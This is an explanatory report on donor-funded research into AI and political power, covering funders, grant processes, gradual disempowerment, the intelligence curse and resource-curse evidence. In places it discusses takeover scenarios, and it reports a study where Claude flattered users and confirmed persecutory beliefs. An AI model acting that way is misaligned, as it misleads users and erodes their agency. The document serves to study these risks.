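# Donor-Funded Research on AI and Political Power Since 2023

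## The donors, the research and what political economy means

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. A handful of private donors paid for much of its growth. For most of that time, they worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control and people using AI to cause mass harm. Since 2024, the donors have also begun funding research on how AI could shift political power, including cases where every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

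Four ideas recur in this research. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. The intelligence curse is the claim that governments and firms that earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have. Labor leverage is the power people have because they can withhold work that others need. The fear is that AI will take this power away. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people a coup normally needs.

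The donors' umbrella term is "extreme power concentration". In Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), it means a small group using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. The term fits coups better than gradual disempowerment, in which no one has to end up in charge.

### The donors and their money

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest AI safety donor. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's employees find and investigate the grants. Besides AI, Coefficient works on malaria, housing and farm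 animals. Other philanthropists now supply a growing part of its budget, which is the reason Coefficient Giving (2025) gave for the new name.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa. He was also an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*). In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) describes a five-year pledge whose size depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ETH. He gives much of his money on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

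Longview Philanthropy is an adviser that offers tailored recommendations to people who give more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. These clients either pay a recipient directly or put money into one of Longview's pooled funds.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, campaigns on AI and makes grants. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it its largest donation in 2021.

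These donors have ties to one another. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the institute helped fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in the second half of 2023. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants with smaller projects toward Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When all four take up a subject within two years, that is weaker evidence of its importance than if they had each chosen it independently.

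### How a grant comes about

A request for proposals is a donor's public call for grant applications on a stated subject. It gives the conditions and usually a deadline, and researchers the donor has never met can apply. Longview's 2026 call listed twelve areas, including secret loyalties (hidden dispositions of an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose), mass surveillance and, ninth on the list, "Political economy for a changed world". Applicants described their project in 300 words. Longview said it would judge them on their track record, judgment, costs and risks, and on their "theory of change", meaning a credible account of how the work would help people understand or reduce the danger.

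Other donors run their calls differently. For the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, applicants wrote up to eight pages, outside experts reviewed them in confidence, and a panel ranked the results. For Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which they could complete in about an hour, and only promising applicants wrote a full proposal.

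Many grants begin without a call for proposals. Longview Philanthropy's staff draw up a long list of projects, investigate the best in two stages, and recommend a project only if at least two staff members find it exceptional. In *Grantmaking*, Longview promises the client a written report that includes the best case against the grant.

In a regrant, a donor pays an intermediary, which chooses who gets the money. One of the Future of Life Institute's thirteen awards on power concentration went to the Center for AI Safety, which planned to issue its own request for proposals on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from openly released language models. Adding the award to the grants made from it would count the same dollars twice. The title of the Institute's call can also mislead, since readers would not guess from it that some of the money was meant for this technical problem.

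The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most unusual procedure, called the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each round it recruits a small group of "recommenders" and uses software to simulate what would happen if the donor delegated money to each of them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each recommender first estimates, for every application, how much good each further dollar would do. The recommenders then take turns in the simulation, and on each turn the software assigns money to the application where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which cases to discuss, change their estimates if they wish, and run the simulation again. Meanwhile the donor rates how much he values deferring to each recommender, and he can still adjust the final amounts.

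Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, score applicants in points per dollar. Ana gives a group that studies coups 10 and every other applicant 5, while Ben gives the group zero and every other applicant 8. A committee that averaged their scores would turn the group down, since it would get 5 and the others 6.5. Under the S-Process, the group receives money on Ana's turns, and Ben's zero affects only his own share. The fund says that it favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its results do not represent the recommenders' average opinion.

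The same pattern appears in real grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists ACS Research, a Prague group whose members wrote much of the work on gradual disempowerment. Of the $706,000 the group was to receive, $689,000 came from the three recommenders on one specialized track. A simulated recommender that averages everyone's figures contributed nothing, though this may only mean the others had already met the need. A grant like this is good evidence that someone on the panel cared a great deal about the group, but weak evidence of Tallinn's own views on political economy. Because the money was for general support, the grant also does not show which of the group's projects persuaded the recommender.

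Applicants normally first need a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that someone chosen by Tallinn or the fund can approve. More than 95 percent of evaluated applications have one, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). The fund's answers to applicants state that it publishes recommendations and that other entities pay all the grants. A round takes six to eight months.

### Political economy, and a tax on AI profits

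Political economy is the study of how economic resources and political power shape each other. In the early nineteenth century, the phrase meant economics. Today economists, political scientists and sociologists practice it, and they tend to ask different questions about the same event.

If a government taxed companies' AI profits at 30 percent and distributed the revenue to its citizens, an economist would ask who bears the tax and how it affects investment. In the simplest model, a tax on pure profit does not change how a firm behaves. The price that maximizes its profit before tax also maximizes the 70 percent it keeps, so the firm leaves its price unchanged and its owners bear the whole tax. Real taxes rarely work this way. Part of reported profit is the return investors require to build data centers, so taxing it means fewer data centers. Companies can also book their profits in another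 country.

A political scientist would ask how such a tax could pass and why it would survive. It would cost a few firms billions each while millions of citizens each gained a little, and small groups with much at stake usually organize better than large groups with little. If the tax succeeds and comes to supply most of the state's revenue, the state starts to resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. Officials may then have more reason to serve the AI companies than the voters.

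A sociologist would ask whether citizens see the payment as something they are owed or as charity, and whether the officials who set the rate and the executives who pay it socialize with each other or move between government and company jobs. Many people have joined unions and learned to act together at work, so a sociologist would also ask who would organize to defend the payment if those jobs disappear and a later government wants to cut it.

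The fields overlap, and many economists study lobbying. But the economist's calculation, taken alone, assumes a government willing to collect the money and distribute it. The main dispute in research on AI and power is whether governments would be willing to do so.

### What came before 2024

Until 2023 these donors' AI money went mostly to other questions. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger dates the organization's work on AI safety to 2015 and recalls that at first it mainly paid for training programs and young research centers. One large subject was technical alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Another was the governance of AI models through safety tests, company policies, controls on chips and international agreements. Open Philanthropy's staff also built models to estimate when AI could do most human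 work and how fast the economy might then expand. Ajeya Cotra published a long forecast of this kind in 2020, and Tom Davidson published a study of explosive growth in 2021. These models dealt with the size and timing of the change much more than with who would hold power after it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for the second half of 2023 look similar. They went to groups that study the inner workings of AI models, training programs, policy institutes and defenses against engineered pandemics. No grant on the list has coups, labor's share of income or the distribution of power as its stated subject. The nearest is a grant to the Center for Election Science, which promotes alternative voting methods. The grant titles are only a rough guide, though, because many are labeled just "general support", and ACS Research was already among the recipients. Open Philanthropy's call on AI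 governance is clearer evidence because it stated what the donor wanted. It listed six areas, including one on the speed and timing of AI progress but none on political economy.

Research on the subject was well under way outside these grant lists before 2024. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argued that AI could make everyone better off if the winners compensated the losers, but could leave workers poorer if redistribution proved too costly or never happened. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) listed inequality, oligopoly and a strengthened totalitarianism among the risks of advanced AI. Dafoe worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy supported. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms commit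 in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has enriched ordinary people only when they had the power to claim a share. The donors added public calls that named the concentration of power as a subject in its own right.

### From 2024 to 2026

- February 2024: In Future of Life Institute's *Realising Aspirational Futures* (2024), the institute invites designs for bodies that could govern human-level AI and spread its benefits.
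- July 1, 2024: Applications close for two new tracks, Freedom and Fairness, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) directs at concentrations of authority and at monopoly, among other things.
- July 8, 2024: Applications close for a fellowship on AI and market power from a donor outside AI safety, under the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024).
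- July 30, 2024: The Future of Life Institute begins reviewing proposals on AI-driven power concentration.
- January 2025: Jan Kulveit of ACS Research and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment*.
- April 2025: Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar publish *AI-Enabled Coups* at Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.
- April 2025: Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine publish *The Intelligence Curse*.
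- 2025: The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to ACS Research and Forethought.
- November 18, 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- July 2, 2026: Longview closes its call on extreme power concentration.

Davidson was involved in much of this history. He modeled economic growth at Open Philanthropy, then wrote about coups. In his letter, Berger counts Davidson among the senior strategists who left in 2025 and names Forethought as a good home for such work. The donor may have changed its priorities, or it may have let the subject move elsewhere.

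One question is whether the arguments are sound, given what is known about states, firms and workers. Another is whether the funding reflects a turn toward political economy or the older concern with catastrophe in a new setting. These questions need separate answers because donors can fund weak arguments as well as strong ones.

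## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI catastrophe that, unlike those in most accounts, requires neither a machine that escapes control nor a person who misuses one. In this account, companies, governments and consumers adopt AI because it does some job better or more cheaply than a person would. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together these decisions remove the main reason institutions have had to look after people, which is that institutions could not run without them. The same six researchers presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

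### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems responsive through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that hurt people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
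5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end might not be able to keep themselves alive.

Voting, boycotts and campaigns are forms of explicit control. The paper's more original idea is implicit alignment, which means that institutions tend to serve people because the institutions cannot run without them. Suppose a city's tap water becomes unsafe. Residents can vote the mayor out, but even a mayor who never faces an election has a reason to fix the pipes, because the city needs healthy people to drive buses, staff offices and run factories. If machines did that work, the mayor would no longer have that reason, and residents would have only their votes.

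Kulveit and colleagues write that people hardly notice implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. That also makes the idea hard to test. Even the cruelest governments of the past needed people to work and carry out orders. The nearest real cases are rentier states. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one critic said the paper offered some evidence of this kind but needed more, along with more concrete scenarios.

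### What each system would lose

In the economy, people are both workers and customers. In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas earn wages by supplying coffee, and customers buy it with money they earned elsewhere. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and can buy less unless money reaches them some other way. AI would also take over choices about hiring, suppliers and investment, because a firm that insisted on human review would be slower than its rivals. Even the expectation of AI can make workers easier to replace, since a student who thinks software will soon do accounting has less reason to study it, and firms have less reason to train accountants.

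To support its picture of today's economy, the paper puts US consumer spending at around 70 percent of GDP and labor's share of GDP at around 60 percent, a level it describes as stable for over a century. The first figure is sound, since consumer spending was about 68 percent of GDP in 2024. The second is shakier, because the database the paper cites, the Penn World Table, begins in 1950 and cannot show a century of stability. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics measure of labor's share, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell by several percentage points after 2000 and by 2025 was near the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947.

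Consumer spending rose slightly as a share of GDP over the two decades in which labor's share fell, so households must have made up the difference from investments, government payments, borrowing or lower saving. This does not show that they could do the same if wages vanished.

Wages may not give much warning either. In a simplified model in the paper, pay rises at first because cheap automated work makes human work more valuable while many tasks still need people. Pay then collapses before AI has taken over every task, because too many workers compete for the few that remain.

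*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a formal model in which human wages fall as soon as AI does any work. The wage starts at 1 and shrinks to e^(−λL), where L is the share of labor that AI performs and λ sets how strongly AI displaces people. If λ is 3, the wage has fallen by 78 percent by the time AI does half the work. The exponential shape is an assumption. The model also defines human economic power as the human share of all labor income, so people who live on dividends have none, and the model cannot test whether owning capital would protect people.

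Kulveit and colleagues apply ideas from evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas, habits and beliefs compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed human hosts. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who adopt it, while a sect that told its followers to stop eating would soon die out. AI can already write and recommend cultural material, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become an audience as well. A belief could then spread even if it harmed everyone who held it, because machines would keep circulating it.

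A proposed early example of a culture without human hosts is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies then adopted the persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak evidence because fascinated users did most of the spreading.

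*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people form the values they use to govern everything else there. It asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and weakened trust in institutions. It cites only one publication for this, from 2014, which is too early to establish what happened in the following decade.

States need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Police officers come from the population they control and can refuse orders, and officials can use some judgment when applying rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do this work without refusing, monitor the public more closely, and help the state stop protests before they grow. It might also draft laws too complex for citizens to understand without AI. Elections could continue while ministers approved whatever the AI systems had prepared.

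### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people earn all the income in an economy of 100 units, and after AI takes over they earn 300 units in an economy of 10,000. This is relative disempowerment. GDP figures would show a boom and people would be three times as rich, but their share of income would have fallen from 100 percent to 3 percent, and nearly everything the economy builds would serve purposes other than theirs.

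Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs. Land and energy are limited, and a data center can outbid a farm for both. If competition from AI made food twenty times as expensive, a person whose money had grown from 100 units to 300 could buy less food than before.

Whether relative disempowerment alone would be a disaster depends on who or what controls the other 97 percent, and for what purpose. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's living standard falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own goals.

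### How a loss in one system spreads

Governments might restrain markets through regulation, and public opinion might restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can carry harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes.

A loop of this kind might begin with a freight company that replaces its dispatchers with AI. It spends some of the added profit on lobbying against a rule that a person must approve each route, and on advertising that presents the rule as outdated. Legislators hear more from the company than from its former dispatchers, and they repeal the rule. Competitors that had kept their dispatchers only because of the rule now dismiss them. The industry then has more money and fewer employees, and it campaigns against a more important rule.

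A remedy can also add to people's disempowerment. If the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that has less need of them. The paper describes this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

Whether people's loss of influence levels off depends on how strong these effects are. Suppose each unit of influence people lose leads, through politics and culture, to a further loss of g units. The total loss is then 1 + g + g² and so on, which approaches 2 units if g is 0.5 but grows without limit if g is 1 or more. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking such interactions but do not estimate their strength, so they show that a runaway loss is conceivable but not that it is likely.

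Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People in it slide toward catastrophe without organizing, striking back or changing their minds, which he finds implausible given how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He somewhat overstates his case, because the paper he criticizes discusses regulation and cultural resistance before arguing that they may fail. But it covers why resistance would fail much more thoroughly than when resistance has succeeded. Jedlička is not optimistic, however, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

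### People who own the capital

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote a detailed critique called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own companies, land and computer chips, and that AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, copies will multiply and compete for the same work until pay barely covers the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax any surplus and give it to people.

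Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, had already argued against relying on ownership to keep humans in power in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even in countries where nobody took their property by force.

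Millidge gives three reasons. Factories and railways earned far more than land. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that funded their own expansion with little outside investment. Nobody could tell in advance which ventures would succeed, so investors could not charge each founder the most he would have paid for capital, and founders kept part of the gains.

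One reader answered that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Others replied that only a small part of the old landowning class survives. Either way, the aristocracy's decline fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, since aristocrats lost their rank but seldom went hungry.

A more damaging reply in the same discussion is that industrialists and laborers had interests of their own. An aristocrat who owned a fifth of the capital would probably have kept that share if he had also commanded a fifth of all industrialists and laborers, every one of them devoted to making him richer. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the owners are in that position. Millidge's argument therefore works best for AI systems that act on their own behalf.

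Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Without wages, people would rely much more on courts and tax offices. A colleague who replied on his behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership guarantees control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. If that is the right comparison, the transfer of power to AI would look more like a revolution than a slow drift.

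The colleague also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest.

Davidson's objection succeeds against the claim that all of humanity would lose economic power. It offers little reassurance to people who own almost nothing, and he agrees that the same forces point toward a heavy concentration of wealth. The Oxford economist Carvalho reached a similar view in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that AI could end the mutual dependence of capital and labor, leaving elites with no reason to support public schools or a basic income. He presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. He also thinks total output could shrink, because people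 who compete with AI may stop acquiring skills. Kulveit and colleagues describe a boom, so the two accounts disagree about what the first signs would look like.

### AI systems that serve their users

Davidson argues that if everyone had a truthful and highly capable AI adviser, the advisers would warn people that they were losing control and help them prevent it. He finds it especially hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies could lose power this way. He roughly guesses that every human losing power even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He adds that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be very good, given how badly people often decide.

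The two sides mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit means a system that does what its developer wants and approves of. Such a system could serve a ministry or a corporation faithfully without serving any particular person. He argues that if a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials end up approving decisions they no longer make, and if the systems are loyal to the president, the country has become a personal dictatorship. He leaves out systems bound to obey courts, legislatures and written law, which would spread control among several groups of people. His dilemma is a real problem for designers of such systems, but it does not prove that every design fails.

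The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome even if developers learn to make AI obey its users, because those users will keep voluntarily giving it more power.

Davidson then looked for the best case against his own position. Companies might stop selling truthful AI if they find that customers prefer AI that flatters them, and governments might prefer systems that justify their policies. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

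*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what users like. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

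Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote entire romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

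In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. This supports Davidson's worry about flattery, at least for immediate approval. Some users later told Claude that they regretted sending messages it had written.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. More than 95 percent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this was a lenient check because the scale has only four levels, and "mild" and "moderate" counted as agreement.

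The study measures a narrower kind of disempowerment than the original argument describes, since it counts a well-informed person who acts on her own values as empowered even if she has no job and her vote changes nothing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two kinds are linked. In their account, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If those teams win, and their members have let the AI choose for them, important work may drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

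### Competition and restraint

Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who keep people involved will eventually lose out to those who do not. Davidson replies that competition pushes firms to use AI, which is different from giving it property. An owner could let AI run a business unsupervised and still own the business. He also notes that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they have a good chance of agreeing on limits.

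He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race. A government that races alone gains 5 in the first year, but from then on the other races too. The cheat therefore gains 2 extra once and loses 2 in every later year, so a government that cares enough about the future does better by holding back. But if a single year of racing alone wins a lead that the other side can never close, the other side can no longer punish the cheat, and the agreement can't be enforced.

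One of the paper's authors gave Davidson other reasons for doubt. Rivals who would both gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Leaders may also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. Once some leaders do, others must compete with them in the meantime.

Researchers took up the same dispute in July 2025 at a workshop that Duvenaud and colleagues organized on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented research with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition has sometimes pushed states to protect their own citizens less. Liam Patell of the research institute GovAI answered with a model from evolutionary game theory in which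 two competing states can reach a stable outcome where both preserve their citizens' welfare. The model shows that competition does not always destroy welfare, but it does not establish that real states would settle on the good outcome or that the result holds when many states compete.

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked at the same event whether good values can survive against rivals that care only about expansion. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), an attendee's notes, records two disadvantages he distinguished. Making AI safe can take extra time and money, and good values can rule out profitable actions. Better engineering might remove the first disadvantage, but the second would remain as long as people held those values.

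Davidson also asks why anyone should work on this now, since a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, whereas a coup or a hostile AI may leave them no second chance. Kulveit and colleagues think delay is dangerous because the process would weaken the voters, officials and public debate that a response requires. Early measurements would help settle this, since they could show, while people can still act, whether they are losing influence.

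### Indicators and open questions

The paper proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. It also proposes comparing how much popular culture comes from people and how much from AI, and tracking whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Some of these measurements would be hard to interpret. Laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them, and an executive who signs whatever AI recommends would still be recorded as the person who decided.

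*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful influence. The number is shorthand and does not show who holds the influence. The paper's definition of permanence is more useful. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. By this test, a society that lets AI run its power grid has not permanently disempowered itself if it can still change the system's instructions or switch to another system. A good indicator would therefore record both who made a decision and whether people can reverse it.

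After the first workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed a plausible way for human interests to survive AGI, and that the best available plan was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions.

A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. The draft program in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included Anton Korinek on the economics of advanced AI and Millidge on when competition produces values that people would recognize. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists political economy first among the themes for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. The organizers asked how political systems could adapt once people are no longer necessary, and whether any stable arrangement would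 preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage.

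## The intelligence curse: governments that stop depending on workers

A government funded by taxes has a financial reason to want healthy, educated taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue briefly that AI could remove this reason, and Drago and Laine (2025) develop the argument into a theory in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the resource curse, the supposed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poorer and less free than countries with more varied economies.

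Longview Philanthropy has since taken up the idea. It is easier to check against evidence than gradual disempowerment as a whole, because political scientists have studied oil states for decades.

### Replacing workers from the bottom up

Drago and Laine begin with the example of a large office firm in 2030, where an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Few firms dismiss everyone at once, because the system still makes mistakes and mass layoffs look bad. Most hire fewer graduates, then dismiss the remaining juniors when a recession or a poor quarter gives managers an excuse. Better systems later replace middle managers, then senior ones, until only the top executives are left. Some boards might replace even them, though Drago and Laine admit this step is their most speculative.

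"The Intelligence Curse" calls the process pyramid replacement. It acknowledges that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow the process, and that work that depends on prestige or personal contact may take longer to replace. If firms do stop hiring graduates before they lay off existing staff, layoff figures would be a poor early warning.

They next consider capital, which includes data centers, machines and software, and the money to buy them. At present an investor can't easily turn money into excellent work. Talented people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognize them, and many care more about their project than their pay. An AI system has none of these drawbacks. Its owner can run as many copies as she can afford chips for, and it will do dull work as readily as interesting work. Money would then buy results more directly, and talented people without money would lose their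 usual way to get ahead.

Drago and Laine therefore expect the distribution of wealth at the moment of automation to become more or less permanent. They think owners will be able to buy the kind of talent that aristocrats in Millidge's history could not, and that let founders overtake them.

### What schooling is worth to a treasury

According to the essays, governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. The intelligence curse is mainly about the first of these reasons.

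The following example, which is not from the essays, shows how the incentive could disappear. Suppose a state taxes labor income at 30 percent, and schooling for a group of children costs 10 and raises their labor income by 40. The state gets back 12, a profit of 2. If AI then becomes able to do much of the work the children were studying for, the same schooling raises their income by only 10. The state gets back 3 and loses 7.

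| Rise in labor income | Tax the state gets back | State's result after paying 10 | What the pupils keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | +2 | 28 |
| 20 | 6 | −4 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | −7 | 7 |

The treasury stops making a profit on schooling once the gain falls below about 33, so AI could change the government's calculation by reducing education's value by less than a fifth. When schooling adds 20, it is still a good investment for the country, which spends 10, but the treasury loses money. When schooling adds only 10, the country just recovers its cost, and the case for schooling has to rest on something other than wages.

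Drago and Laine use this reasoning against the common reply that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. They say that parents may well want human teachers, but that governments will have no incentive to fund the schools.

The example leaves out politics. Suppose closing the schools would raise the governing party's chance of losing the next election by 10 percentage points, and staying in office is worth 100 to the party. The closure saves 7, but the party loses 10 on average, so the schools stay open. Fear of a revolt can have the same effect in a dictatorship. Some officials would also run schools at a loss because they think children should learn to read. Democracies already pay for the pensions and medical care of retired people who will never repay the cost in taxes. But those retirees live among workers who expect the same treatment later, and it is less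 clear how well votes would protect people if almost nobody could withhold work that the state needs.

A government with 1,000 in oil revenue still gets back 12 for every 10 it spends on schools, so if it neglects them, it must have another reason. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, suggest that welfare spending brings a lower relative return in such countries and that rulers do not want the political changes that come with a modern, educated population. AI could reduce the return on school spending itself, to less than 12 for every 10 spent. The argument about AI is stronger than the analogy with oil in that respect, but this also means that oil states offer only indirect evidence for it.

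### What oil does to governments

An economic rent is income above the cost of producing something, counting a normal return for the investor as part of that cost. Oil that costs $10 a barrel to extract and sells for $70 yields a large rent. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study largely about Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people take part in producing it.

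Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, described how oil income might keep a country authoritarian. When a government does not need taxes, people have less reason to demand a say. The government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, and pay for more soldiers and police. Because the oil industry employs few people, growth may not bring the education and specialized jobs that help citizens elsewhere organize.

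Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil exports as a share of GDP. Oil exporters were less democratic five years later than he would expect from their income, their previous regime, the Muslim share of their population, and their membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and sends little money straight to the state.

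Ross had less success showing why. When he took account of how far each state relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by 17 percent. Government spending accounted for 7 percent and military spending for 6, so most of the effect remained unexplained. He also reported in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, so oil exporters may have been undemocratic for some older reason unrelated to oil.

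Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their case on this weakness. They assembled data going back to 1800, followed countries over time, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one and found only eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. Andersen and Ross objected that this count had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

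Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross think this changed because governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the private foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

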